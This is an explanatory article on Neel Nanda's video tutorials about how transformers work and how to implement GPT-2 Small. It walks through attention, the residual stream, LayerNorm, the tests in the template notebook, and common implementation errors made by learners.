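# Neel Nanda's video tutorials "What is a Transformer?" and "Implementing GPT-2 From Scratch"

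## What the two videos are and what a viewer needs to know first

"What is a Transformer?" and "Implementing GPT-2 From Scratch" are video tutorials by Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the inner workings of language models. They teach the transformer, the neural network architecture behind modern language models. The first video explains the concepts and lasts about an hour. In the second, which lasts about 80 minutes, Nanda codes GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The second video comes with a template notebook of Python code that runs in a web browser on Google's Colab service. The parts of the model are left blank for the viewer to write, and each has tests to run. A completed version, called the Clean Transformer Demo, is also available.

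Nanda's *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* is for people who have one weekend to try some research on how language models work. In it, he marks the first video as important and the second as recommended. He allows two to eight hours for the notebook and thinks it is worth starting even for someone who won't finish it. His quick route goes from the first video straight to a demo of his own software for inspecting models, and then to picking an open problem.

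Both videos were probably online by 20 January 2023, though the exact publication date is unclear. One aggregator lists them under 1 May 2023, which looks too late. Nanda wrote the guide for a hackathon that Alignment Jam (2023) ran from 20 to 23 January, and the guide links to both videos and the notebook. He could have added the links afterwards, but that is less likely because watching the first video is step one of his quick route. *transformers explained again*, notes by a learner who wrote the code along with Nanda's video, dates from spring 2023, which also fits a January release better than one in May.

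### Nanda and his field

If the January date is right, the tutorials date from a short period when Nanda was working on his own. He had studied mathematics at Cambridge, then worked at the AI company Anthropic with Chris Olah on "transformer circuits", an attempt to take transformers apart and find the algorithms inside them. When he recorded an interview for the podcast AXRP (2023), released that February, he was doing independent research and making teaching material, and was about to join DeepMind's language model interpretability team.

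Before making the two tutorials, Nanda recorded a three-hour walkthrough of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, an Anthropic paper he had helped write. He recorded it late one evening in a call booth, using a laptop microphone. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he recalled that several people told him the paper had made no sense to them until they heard the walkthrough. That recording is for people who want to get through a long, dense research paper. The two tutorials are more basic and start with the transformer itself, the model that the paper analyses.

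Mechanistic interpretability is a field that studies the numbers inside a trained neural network to try to work out which algorithms the network has learned. On AXRP, Nanda compared it to reverse engineering a compiled program. A compiler turns source code that people can read into machine instructions that people mostly can't, and a reverse engineer tries to recover the source code from those instructions. With a neural network, nobody wrote the source code, because an automatic training process produced the numbers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, sets the ambitious goal of a complete account of the network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode, which is a program written out in plain steps.

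One of Nanda's own results is an example of such an account. He studied a small transformer that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. He found that the network handled the numbers as rotations around a circle. Adding two numbers means turning by one angle and then by the other, and because a full turn leads back to the start, the sum wraps around as it does on a clock. He found the sines and cosines among the network's internal numbers, and the trigonometric identities that combined them.

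That was a tiny model with a tidy task, and large language models may not contain anything as clean. Nanda told The Inside View that the field starts from a "bold hypothesis" that there is structure to find, and that researchers very easily fool themselves. His motive for looking is safety. He argued on AXRP that if people build systems as capable as themselves, it may be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether such a system shares their aims or has learned to deceive them, so he would like to be able to look inside.

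### Why every operation matters

Most people who use neural networks never need this much detail. In a guide to the prerequisites for interpretability research, Nanda and Smith write that you can often treat the model as a black box in ordinary machine learning, but that researchers in this field have to understand "all of the moving parts" and how they fit together.

A finding from the Anthropic work illustrates the point. Suppose the name "Neel Nanda" has come up five times in a text, and now "Neel" appears again. A transformer will predict "Nanda", but it needs two steps to do so. Attention, the operation that fetches information from earlier in the text, compares the current word with each earlier word separately, and at first the information it can match on at "Nanda" does not include the preceding word. The first step therefore copies the information that the previous word was "Neel"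 to the position of "Nanda", and the second step looks for that information. Researchers call the unit that performs the second step an induction head. Nanda and his colleagues first found it in toy models with two layers, and he has since seen it in models of up to 70 billion parameters. Someone who did not know how attention compares words would have no reason to look for the first step.

Explanations of the transformer were already easy to find when Nanda made his. Nanda and Smith recommend two others as alternative introductions, *Transformers for Software Engineers* by Nelson Elhage and the well-known *Illustrated Transformer*. An older version of their guide also set an exercise, to code a tiny GPT-2 and train it, with links to sample code. When a reader complained that the links were dead, Nanda replied that he had since made his own tutorial, which "(in my extremely biased opinion)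 is better esp for interpretability". He mentioned only the notebook and its tests in support. There was little material for newcomers to interpretability. Even in 2024, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* described the most accessible introductions, including Nanda's, as scattered across blog posts and lists.

Nanda and Smith claim that anyone who fills in the notebook without copying and pasting "basically fully" understands the transformer architecture.

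### What the viewer should bring

The tutorials assume some Python, a rough idea of what a neural network is, and matrix multiplication. For research in the field, Nanda and Smith ask for more, including enough linear algebra that a change of basis feels natural, basic probability, the chain rule from calculus, and the basics of PyTorch, a Python library for building neural networks. But they suggest learning only enough PyTorch to fit a straight line to some data on Colab, and they warn readers against preparing too much.

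A vector is a list of numbers, such as (3, 4). A matrix is a grid of numbers, such as one with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). Multiplying the vector by this matrix means taking each row in turn, multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in the vector, and adding the products. The first row gives 1×3 + 2×4 = 11 and the second gives 0×3 + 1×4 = 4, so the result is the vector (11, 4). A neural network is largely a long chain of such multiplications, with simple steps in between, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Without those steps, the whole chain would be equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix.

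Beginners often confuse parameters with activations. In the same example, the four numbers in the matrix are parameters. They start out random, training gradually adjusts them, and then they stay fixed. The numbers 11 and 4 are activations, which the network computes again for each input. If the input were (1, 0) instead, the activations would be (1, 0), but the matrix would be the same. GPT-2 Small has about 124 million parameters.

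A transformer takes whole numbers as input, so a separate program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of text that each have their own number in a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "history", together with the space before it, is typically one token. Rarer words are split into more than one; on AXRP, Nanda gave the example of "nappies", which takes two. A procedure called byte-pair encoding builds the vocabulary. It starts with the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text, so that it can represent any text. It then finds the most common pair of neighbouring entries in a large body of text, adds the pair as a new entry, and repeats. A space followed by the letter t is an early addition. OpenAI ran 50,000 rounds for GPT-2 and added one marker for the end of a text, for a total of 50,257 tokens.

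A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, so a vector is a tensor with one dimension and a matrix is a tensor with two. Its shape lists its size along each dimension. Two texts of five tokens each form an input tensor of shape [2, 5], which holds ten integers. Inside GPT-2 Small, each token gets a vector of 768 numbers, so the shape becomes [2, 5, 768], or 7,680 numbers. The learner's notes in *transformers explained again* correctly give 768 for the model in the video but wrongly give 2,048 for GPT-2 in general, since even the largest version uses 1,600. The same learner says the form of the model's inputs and outputs was among the things that took longest to work out, and Nanda and Smith say that handling tensors, especially multiplying them, is the main way people go wrong with PyTorch.

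The model outputs logits, which are raw scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means the model gives that token a higher probability of coming next. The model produces a full set of logits at each position in the text, so the output for the two short texts above has the shape [2, 5, 50,257], which is just over half a million numbers. Logits can be negative, and the logits at a position don't add up to any fixed total.

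Softmax is the function that turns them into probabilities. It raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each score, which makes everything positive, and then divides each result by the total, which makes them sum to 1. Imagine a vocabulary of only three tokens and a text that breaks off after "the most important event in human":

| Possible next token | Logit | e to that power | Probability |
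|---|---|---|---|
| history | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| life | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| soup | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The third column adds up to 11.11, and 7.39 divided by 11.11 gives 0.67. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, so logits of 102, 101 and 100 would give exactly the same probabilities. A token whose logit is one higher than another token's is always about 2.7 times as probable.

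Training also uses these probabilities. The training text contains the true next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the next token is "history" and 2.41 if it is "soup". Training changes the parameters to lower the average loss over a vast amount of text. Softmax is also used in the middle of the model, where attention applies it to turn scores for the earlier tokens into weights.

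## How a transformer works, as the first video teaches it

"What is a Transformer?" explains how GPT-2 Small turns tokens into logits. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, a long reference document by Nanda, describes the same model and links to both videos.

### From text to logits

arena-in-12-weeks' *Transformers from scratch*, a study guide for a course on the subject, follows the sentence "The cat sat on the mat" through the model. The tokenizer splits it into six tokens, one per word, and all but the first include the space before the word. That space matters. The name "Ralph" is a single token when a space comes before it, and otherwise it becomes "R" and "alph". The guide also puts GPT-2's end-of-text marker at the front, which makes seven positions.

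The model first looks up each token of the text in a table, which holds a row of 768 learned numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. A second table has a row for each of 1,024 positions, and the model adds each position's row to the row of the token there. This gives the model information about word order, because attention compares positions in pairs and by itself takes no account of where they are in the text. The size of the second table also limits GPT-2 to texts of at most 1,024 tokens.

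The seven vectors then pass through 12 blocks, each made of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. After the last block, a final LayerNorm rescales each vector. The unembedding multiplies each rescaled vector by a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary, which gives 50,257 logits at each position.

GPT-2 uses the same table for the unembedding as for the first lookup, which Nanda dislikes. In a model with no blocks, leaving aside positions and LayerNorm, the score for "Obama" after "Barack" would be the dot product of the two tokens' rows (the sum of the products of their matching numbers). The dot product is the same in either order, so "Barack" would score just as highly after "Obama", and the blocks have to correct for this.

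The logits at " sat" predict the token after " sat". On this sentence, GPT-2 Small's top guess is " on" after " sat" and " the" after " on", both correct. After the second "the" it ranks " floor" above " mat", and after " mat" it predicts a comma. Continuing the text requires only that last prediction, but training uses the earlier ones, because the text already contains the right answers. A text of 1,024 tokens has 1,023 known next tokens, so a single run gives 1,023 losses to average.

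This only works if the model hides later tokens from earlier positions. If information from " on" could reach the position of " sat", the model could get a low loss by copying the answer, which it couldn't do when predicting new text. Stevens made a list called *Questions I had about transformers* while watching Nanda's videos. In it, he wondered whether the predictions at earlier positions were trivial, since the model had already received the tokens it was predicting. ChatGPT told him they were, which is wrong because the earlier positions have no access to those tokens. Hiding later tokens also saves work when the model generates text. A new token at the end can't change any earlier vector, so software can store those vectors and compute only the new position.

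### The residual stream

Each layer adds its output to the vector it started from. If x is the vector at some position when it enters a block, the block computes:

a = x + attention(LayerNorm(x))

y = a + MLP(LayerNorm(a))

Attention also uses the vectors at earlier positions, which this notation leaves out. The result y goes into the next block. Call the starting vector x₀, and call the outputs of the attention and MLP layers in the first block A₁ and M₁. After one block the vector is x₀ + A₁ + M₁, and after two it is x₀ + A₁ + M₁ + A₂ + M₂. After all 12:

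final vector = token embedding + position embedding + A₁ + M₁ + … + A₁₂ + M₁₂

That is a sum of 26 vectors, each 768 numbers long. Later terms depend on earlier ones because each layer computes its output from the sum so far.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the Anthropic paper that Nanda explained in his three-hour walkthrough, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and base their analysis on it. They trace the idea of adding a layer's output to its input back to older designs such as highway networks, and say that many of the paper's conceptual points may not be new either. The stream does no processing of its own, and they treat it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding a vector.

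Nanda finds it more helpful to picture a transformer in terms of the residual stream than as the usual chain in which each layer feeds the next. His reasons are that the stream carries far more information than any single layer adds, and that a layer's output often goes unused until two or more layers later. A technique called the logit lens supports this view. A researcher takes the stream after one of the middle blocks, skips the remaining blocks, and applies the final LayerNorm and unembedding. Often the right token already has a high probability, and the later blocks only refine the prediction.

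Space in the stream is probably scarce. GPT-2 Small's MLP layers contain 36,864 neurons in total, which all write to the same 768 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads free up space by writing the negative of what they read. Nanda also uses scarcity to explain why the position numbers are added to the token's vector instead of being given their own dimensions, which nothing else could then use. According to Stevens, Nanda said that the stream is shared memory and probably holds more features than it has dimensions.

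For a researcher, the main benefit of the sum is that it allows a prediction to be divided among the parts of the model that produced it. The logit for a token is the dot product of the final vector with that token's row in the unembedding matrix. Because the final vector is a sum, the researcher can take the dot product with each term separately, and the results add up to the logit. Suppose the stream had only two dimensions and the row for "history" was (1, 2). Leave LayerNorm aside for now, and say that the model wrote three vectors:

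| Source | Vector | Contribution to the "history" logit |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Attention layer | (0, 1) | 2 |
| MLP layer | (2, −1) | 0 |
| Sum | (3, 0) | 3 |

The MLP layer wrote the longest vector but contributed nothing to this logit. Nanda calls the method direct logit attribution. It measures only direct contributions, so it finds the last step of a computation and can miss an early layer that supplies information a later head depends on. To find earlier steps, researchers run the model on two different texts, copy one activation from the first run into the second, and measure how much the answer changes.

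Attribution is most useful when a few parts of the model account for most of its output. Stevens quotes Nanda as saying that we should expect this, because the model's behaviour is a sum of paths through the stream and most paths probably don't matter. Stevens couldn't see why that would follow, and he was right to object, because the algebra equally allows every path to contribute a little. The evidence has to come from trained models. Redwood Research found a good example when it studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". It traced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Nanda admires the work but concedes that Redwood picked an unusually easy task, and he expects others to be harder.

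### Attention, step by step

Each attention layer in GPT-2 Small has 12 heads, and each head has its own parameters. A head starts with the stream vector at each position, after LayerNorm, and computes three shorter vectors from it:

query: q = W_Q x + b_Q

key: k = W_K x + b_K

value: v = W_V x + b_V

Each query, key and value has 64 numbers, a size called d_head. W_Q, W_K and W_V are matrices of parameters, and the b terms are learned vectors called biases. Nanda suggests thinking of a query as a question about what information a position needs, a key as a description of the information a position can provide, and a value as the information itself. These are only intuitions. The three matrices start out random and come to do different jobs because the model uses their results differently.

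The head then works out how much each position should receive from each of the others. For a position i and a possible source j, the score is:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d_head

The causal mask replaces the score with minus infinity wherever j comes after i. Softmax turns the remaining scores for position i into weights that add up to 1, and the masked positions get a weight of exactly zero. The head multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results:

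zᵢ = the sum over j of weight(i, j) × vⱼ

Finally, an output matrix W_O turns the 64 numbers of zᵢ into 768, so the model can add them to the stream. The layer also adds one bias vector, which all its heads share.

Here is a small case with d_head = 2 and three positions. The query at position 3 is (1, 1).

| Position | Key | Value | Query · key | Divided by √2 | e to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
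| 1 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.414 | 4.113 | 0.446 |
| 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.108 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 2 | 1.414 | 4.113 | 0.446 |

The result is 0.446 × (1, 0) + 0.108 × (0, 1) + 0.446 × (0, 0), which is (0.446, 0.108). Positions 1 and 3 get equal weight although their keys differ, because the weight depends only on the key's dot product with the query, which is the same for both. Position 3 has a value of zero, so its weight adds nothing to the result.

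Suppose the same query came from position 2. The mask removes position 3, leaving two scores for the softmax. The weights are 4.113 / 5.113 = 0.804 and 1 / 5.113 = 0.196, so the result is (0.804, 0.196). The weight that position 3 had received is split between the other two positions in proportion to their earlier weights.

Dividing by √d_head keeps the scores from growing as d_head increases. A dot product of 64 terms tends to be larger than one of two terms, and if the numbers are independent with variance 1, its typical size is the square root of the number of terms. Very large scores would put nearly all the weight on one position. Even in the small case, leaving out the division would change the weights to 0.468, 0.063 and 0.468.

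arena-in-12-weeks looks at the first head of the first block in the real model. At " sat" in the cat sentence, that head puts 0.638 of its weight on the marker at the start and 0.175 on " sat" itself. "The" and " cat" share the rest, and the three later tokens get zero. A large weight on the first token can mean that a head is effectively off. The weights must add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is useful to the head, and Nanda describes a starting marker as a resting position.

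The attention weights are activations, and training sets only the matrices that produce them. Stevens came away from the videos thinking that the model learned the weights in advance, which he blamed on Nanda explaining it badly.

He also asked why queries and keys are separate, since W_Q and W_K collapse into one matrix. They do if the biases are left out, because the score then depends only on their product. Doubling every query and halving every key, for example, would leave the scores unchanged. Elhage and colleagues therefore analyse the product, which they associate with where a head moves information from and to. They likewise combine W_V and W_O, which determine what it moves. Keeping W_Q and W_K separate in code is more efficient because together they hold 98,304 numbers, while their product is a 768 by 768 matrix that holds 589,824.

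Where a head takes information from is determined separately from what it takes, and this can cause visible errors. In a model with a single attention layer, one head can raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The current word, "in" or "at", affects only how much the head takes from "keep", and what it takes depends on "keep" alone. So the same head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their small models.

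### One large output matrix or twelve small ones

Most descriptions of attention treat the output step differently. They join the results of all 12 heads into one vector of 12 × 64 = 768 numbers and multiply it by one large output matrix. This gives the same answer as multiplying each head's result by its own small matrix and adding the 12 outputs. To see why, cut the large matrix into 12 blocks of 64 columns. The first block only ever multiplies the numbers from the first head, the second only those from the second head, and so on:

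W_O [z¹, z², …, z¹²] = W_O¹ z¹ + W_O² z² + … + W_O¹² z¹²

The superscripts number the heads. For example, if two heads output the single numbers 2 and 3, and their output weights are 3 and 4, both sides equal 2 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 18.

The joined version is faster because computers handle one large multiplication better than several small ones. Interpretability researchers prefer the sum because it makes each head a separate term in the residual stream. They can then compute one head's contribution to a logit, or delete a head and see what changes. Induction heads are a good argument for studying individual heads. Single heads in different layers carry out the two steps of the mechanism, so describing only whole layers would miss most of it.

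### What the MLP layers do

Information can pass from one position to another only through attention. An MLP layer takes the vector at each position by itself and applies the same parameters everywhere:

MLP(x) = W_out GELU(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

W_in expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, and W_out brings them back to 768. GELU is a smooth version of the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Stevens asked why an MLP layer can't move information between tokens. It can't because its formula takes only one position's vector as input.

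Nanda uses the text "The Eiffel Tower is in" to illustrate how attention and MLP layers divide the work. In his account, earlier layers combine "Eiffel" and "Tower" and look up, mostly in the MLP layers, the fact that the tower is in Paris. They store the result at the position of "Tower", but the prediction has to come from the position of "in". An attention head moves the information there, and the unembedding turns it into a high logit for "Paris".

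An MLP layer's output is also a sum. Each of its 3,072 neurons takes the dot product of the input with one row of W_in, applies GELU, scales one column of W_out by the result, and adds it to the residual stream. In *Patterns and Messages*, McCormick (2025) describes the whole model this way, as the input embedding plus a weighted sum of the outputs of all the heads and neurons.

Writing neurons as a sum doesn't make them easy to understand. Elhage and colleagues developed their framework on models with at most two layers and no MLP layers. They call this a major weakness of their work and say they made much less progress on MLP layers than on attention. In GPT-2 Small, the MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters in the blocks, so the framework best explains the smaller part of the model.

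### LayerNorm and the plain sum

Each layer applies LayerNorm to its input:

LayerNorm(x) = w × (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + b

μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the 768 numbers in the vector, and ε is a constant, 0.00001, that prevents division by zero. The learned vectors w and b rescale and shift each number separately. The usual explanation for LayerNorm is that it keeps the inputs to each layer at a consistent size and makes training more stable. Nanda repeats that explanation but warns that people use LayerNorm because it works, and that such intuitions "can easily be total BS".

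Mandliya points out in *Building GPT-2 From Scratch* that GPT-2 applies LayerNorm before each attention and MLP layer, while the original transformer applied it afterwards. In GPT-2, each layer normalises its own copy of the residual stream, and the stream itself isn't normalised until the final LayerNorm. Normalising the stream after every addition would rescale everything that earlier layers had added, and the final vector would no longer be a plain sum.

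Even so, LayerNorm complicates attribution, because the final LayerNorm comes between the sum and the logits. With w = 1, b = 0 and ε ignored, LayerNorm turns the vector (1, 3), which has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, into (−1, 1). Doubling the input to (2, 6) gives (−1, 1) again, whereas a linear function would have doubled its output. A researcher also can't normalise the parts separately and add the results. If one layer wrote (1, 0) and another wrote (0, 3), normalising each alone would give (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which add up to (0, 0) instead of (−1, 1).

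LayerNorm is hard to analyze only because it divides by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean is linear, and a researcher can merge w and b into the next matrix without changing the model. Elhage and colleagues leave LayerNorm out of their equations on these grounds. Researchers usually handle the division by running the model, recording the standard deviation of the whole vector, and treating it as a constant. In the example, this constant is 1. Subtracting each part's own mean gives (0.5, −0.5) and (−1.5, 1.5), which do add up to (−1, 1).

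The contributions are then exact for that one run, but they don't predict what would happen if the researcher removed a part. Without the first layer's (1, 0), the remaining vector (0, 3) has a standard deviation of 1.5, so LayerNorm turns it into (−1, 1), not the (−1.5, 1.5) implied by the attribution. Later layers would also receive a different input. The Redwood researchers saw this in GPT-2 Small when they disabled one of the heads that copy the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence. Other heads that had done little of the copying began to do more.

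## Writing GPT-2 in the template notebook

In "Implementing GPT-2 From Scratch" and its template notebook, each kind of layer is a separate Python class. Mandliya's rebuild uses the same version of Nanda's library and shows the output along the way.

### Starting from a model that works

The learner first loads a working copy of GPT-2 Small from EasyTransformer, a library that Nanda wrote for inspecting language models and later renamed TransformerLens. The learner will copy parameters from this reference model and compare results with it.

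Mandliya runs the reference model on "I live in France, and I speak", which is nine tokens including the end-of-text marker at the front, and the model predicts " French". The library stores 208 activations from this run, 17 for each block and four others, so a learner can look up the correct values at almost any stage.

The library simplifies GPT-2's parameters by default when it loads them, and this must be switched off for the notebook. The main simplification is folding, which merges the learned scale and shift of each LayerNorm into the next matrix. Suppose a normalised number is 2, the scale is 3, the shift is 1 and the next weight is 5. The result is 5 × (3 × 2 + 1) = 35. Folding replaces these parameters with a weight of 15 and a bias of 5, which give the same result, 15 × 2 + 5 = 35. According to *further comments*, a set of notes on the library's options, it never makes sense to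 think of the scale and the next matrix as separate objects.

That is good advice for analysing a model, but a learner writing LayerNorm needs to treat them separately. After folding, the reference model has no scale or shift to copy. The learner's own LayerNorm would keep its starting values, a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, which happen to be right for a folded model. The finished model would therefore work even if the learner had forgotten the scale and shift. In a similar rebuild, *Understand Transformers through Tensor Shapes*, LP avoids folding for a different reason, to make the LayerNorm activations easier to analyse. Both rebuilds also stop the library from centring some of the matrices, so the parameters stay as OpenAI trained them.

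The learner then writes a configuration that lists the model's sizes. GPT-2 Small has a d_model of 768 (the length of the vector at each position), 12 layers, 12 heads of size 64, an MLP width of 3,072, a context of 1,024 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,257. Every class takes its sizes from this configuration, so the same code can build a smaller model for training.

### LayerNorm and the embeddings

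LayerNorm comes first. This is a shortened version of the class, with shapes for the nine-token prompt:

```python
class LayerNorm(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, cfg):
        super().__init__()
        size = cfg.d_model
        self.w = nn.Parameter(torch.ones(size))      # scale: 768
        self.b = nn.Parameter(torch.zeros(size))     # shift: 768
        self.eps = cfg.layer_norm_eps

    def forward(self, x):                            # 1 x 9 x 768
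        x = x - x.mean(dim=-1, keepdim=True)         # mean: 1 x 9 x 1
        var = x.pow(2).mean(dim=-1, keepdim=True)    # 1 x 9 x 1
        return x / (var + self.eps).sqrt() * self.w + self.b
```

The first function creates the parameters and the second does the computation. The `keepdim` option gives the mean the shape 1×9×1, which lets PyTorch subtract each position's mean from all 768 numbers at that position.

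Embed and PosEmbed each look up rows in their own table, and Embed returns a tensor of shape 1×9×768. PosEmbed always starts from the top of its table, so here it takes the first nine rows, which it repeats for each text in the batch. LP points out that, as a result, the last rows of the position table never change from their random starting values if no training text fills the whole context.

### Einsum, einops and attention

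Attention multiplies tensors with three or four dimensions. In plain PyTorch, the programmer has to track these dimensions by their order. Einsum, a function for multiplying tensors, can use names instead. The programmer names the dimensions of each input and of the output, and einsum sums over any name missing from the output. For example, `"row col, col -> row"` multiplies a matrix by a vector. The einops library uses similar notation to rearrange, average or repeat the entries of a tensor.

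Nanda recommends both because beginners often make mistakes with tensors, and many of these mistakes don't raise an error. For example, the attention scores for a nine-token prompt form a 9×9 grid for each head, so swapping the rows and columns leaves the shape unchanged. Naming the dimensions makes the mistake visible in the code.

Here is the computation in the attention class:

```python
def forward(self, x):                          # 1 x 9 x 768
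    project = "batch pos d_model, head d_model d_head -> batch pos head d_head"
    q = einsum(project, x, self.W_Q) + self.b_Q    # 1 x 9 x 12 x 64
    k = einsum(project, x, self.W_K) + self.b_K    # 1 x 9 x 12 x 64
    v = einsum(project, x, self.W_V) + self.b_V    # 1 x 9 x 12 x 64

    scores = einsum(
        "batch query head d_head, batch key head d_head -> batch head query key",
        q, k) / 64**0.5                        # 1 x 12 x 9 x 9
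    later = torch.ones_like(scores).triu(diagonal=1).bool()
    scores = scores.masked_fill(later, -1e10)
    weights = scores.softmax(dim=-1)           # 1 x 12 x 9 x 9

    z = einsum(
        "batch head query key, batch key head d_head -> batch query head d_head",
        weights, v)                            # 1 x 9 x 12 x 64
    return einsum(
        "batch query head d_head, head d_head d_model -> batch query d_model",
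        z, self.W_O) + self.b_O                # 1 x 9 x 768
```

The positions need two names, `query` and `key`, because the head compares every position with every other. If both were called `pos`, einsum would compare each position only with itself. The `triu` line marks the entries above the diagonal, where the key comes after the query. The code sets those scores to minus ten billion instead of minus infinity, which still gives weights of exactly zero. The last step leaves both `head` and `d_head` out of the output, so einsum adds up the contributions of all 12 heads.

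The MLP class needs two more multiplications, with GELU in between. PyTorch's standard GELU is slightly different from the one in GPT-2, which *GPT-2 in One Function* writes as:

GELU(x) = 0.5x (1 + tanh(√(2/π) (x + 0.044715x³)))

The two never differ by more than about 0.0005. LP uses GPT-2's version, while Mandliya uses PyTorch's standard one.

### What the tests can and can't catch

The notebook has two kinds of test. The first runs the learner's class on random input, such as a tensor of shape 2×4×768, and prints the shapes of the input and output. It catches code that crashes or returns the wrong shape, but an attention class that returned its input unchanged would pass.

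The second copies GPT-2's parameters into the learner's class. It then runs that class and the corresponding part of the reference model on the same input, and prints the percentage of output values that match. In Mandliya's version, two values match if they differ by no more than 0.0001 plus 0.1% of the reference value. The input is usually a stored activation from the reference model, so a mistake in one class doesn't affect the test of another.

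This test catches most errors in the attention formula. Without the causal mask, the first block's output is right only at the last position, which is allowed to attend to every position, so about one ninth of the values would match on the nine-token prompt. Applying softmax to the wrong dimension can make each column of weights add up to 1 instead of each row, which gives an output with the right shape but mostly wrong values. This error also lets some information from later tokens reach earlier positions, even with the mask, because each weight now depends on later queries.

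If the learner forgets to divide by √64, the scores are eight times too large. A position that should get 2.7 times the weight of another would get almost 3,000 times the weight. This error is harder to notice in a model trained from scratch, which can partly compensate by learning smaller queries and keys.

Small errors can go undetected. For example, PyTorch's built-in variance function divides by 767 instead of 768 unless the programmer changes a setting. This makes LayerNorm's output about 0.07% too small before the shift, but almost all the values would still count as matching.

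A misspelled parameter name can also cause confusion. The test copies parameters by name with `strict=False`, which makes PyTorch ignore names that appear on only one side. If the learner writes `W_q` instead of `W_Q`, PyTorch skips that matrix and leaves it random. The percentage will be low with no error message, and the learner may look for a mistake in a formula that is correct. PyTorch's loading function returns a list of the names it couldn't match, so printing that list reveals the misspelling. A parameter with the right name but the wrong shape still causes an error.

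Neither test checks how the learner initialises the parameters, because the first checks only shapes and the second overwrites the starting values. LP draws the initial weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. Mandliya does the same for the embeddings but uses a standard deviation of 1 for the attention, MLP and unembedding matrices, which is wrong. The post ends with a plan to train the same code. The initialisation could cause problems in that training, so Mandliya is too optimistic in expecting any problems to come only from the optimisation or the data.

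### The full model and its parameters

The remaining classes are short. The block class combines the LayerNorm, attention and MLP classes, and Unembed is a single multiplication. The full model runs everything in order and returns logits of shape 1×9×50,257.

LP warns against keeping the blocks in an ordinary Python list, because PyTorch finds parameters in a list only if it is an `nn.ModuleList`. With an ordinary list, PyTorch would neither load nor train any of the 12 blocks, and `strict=False` would again hide the problem.

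A learner who counts the finished model's parameters may get a surprise:

| Part | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Token embedding | 38,597,376 |
| Position embedding | 786,432 |
| 12 attention layers | 28,348,416 |
| 12 MLP layers | 56,669,184 |
| 25 LayerNorms | 38,400 |
| **GPT-2 Small with a shared embedding** | **124,439,808** |
| Separate unembedding matrix | 38,597,376 |
| Unembedding bias | 50,257 |
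| **Model with a separate unembedding** | **163,087,441** |

According to Mandliya, Nanda's implementation keeps the embedding and unembedding separate, so its parameter count should be the larger total. Once the learner loads GPT-2's weights, the two matrices hold the same numbers and the model makes the same predictions as GPT-2. If the learner trains the model from scratch instead, the two matrices can differ. Nanda has called GPT-2 Small an 80-million-parameter model, which probably leaves out the embeddings, since the 12 blocks alone have about 85 million parameters.

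The separate matrix and the bias are probably there so that Nanda's library can fold the final LayerNorm's parameters into them. Apollo Research's *Model Card for gpt2_noLN*, which describes a GPT-2 without LayerNorm, notes that these parameters can't be folded into a shared matrix with no bias. The original GPT-2 has no such bias, so this one should stay at zero. Mandliya correctly excludes it from training. LP tries to do the same, but a misplaced bracket applies the setting to the wrong object, so the bias would change during training.

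### Generating text

The simplest way to generate text is to add the token with the highest logit at the last position to the text and run the model again. Mandliya does this 100 times, starting from a paragraph about a snooker tournament. The model soon gets stuck repeating that the tournament "was played in a closed-door, non-competitive manner". Small models often repeat themselves when they always pick the most likely token, so the repetition doesn't mean the code is wrong.

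Mandliya then runs the reference model to check that the two models agree, but the check doesn't work because the reference model starts from the text that the first model has already extended. Mandliya doesn't properly test the MLP in the post either, because the cell meant for it runs the attention class by mistake. He therefore never measures the effect of using the wrong GELU.

LP's check is much better. It gives both models the same text, compares their top predictions, adds the reference model's choice to the text and repeats. The predictions agreed at all 20 steps. At the last step, the two models' corresponding logits differed by at most 0.000107, which is small enough to be rounding error.

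### Training a small model

The build ends with a brief demonstration of training, which technical problems cut short in the video. The loss compares the logits at each position with the token at the next one, so the code has to drop the last position's logits and the first token. If the learner forgets this shift, the model only has to repeat the current token, and the loss soon falls close to zero.

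A missing causal mask also makes the loss implausibly low, even though the model generates poor text. A quick way to check for this is to change the last token of a prompt and run the model again. The logits at earlier positions should not change.

The starting loss is another check. If the model gave every token the same probability, the loss would be ln(50,257), or about 10.8. Random parameters with a standard deviation of 0.02 make the predictions slightly uneven, so the loss should start at about 11. With Mandliya's unembedding matrix, the logits would be 50 times as large and the loss would start above 100.

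*Lab 04 — Mini Transformer (Solution Walkthrough)*, an exercise from another course, uses this check and adds a second. The model trains on a single batch for 200 steps, and its loss should fall close to zero. Failure suggests a fault in the model or the training loop. A model without a causal mask would pass both checks.

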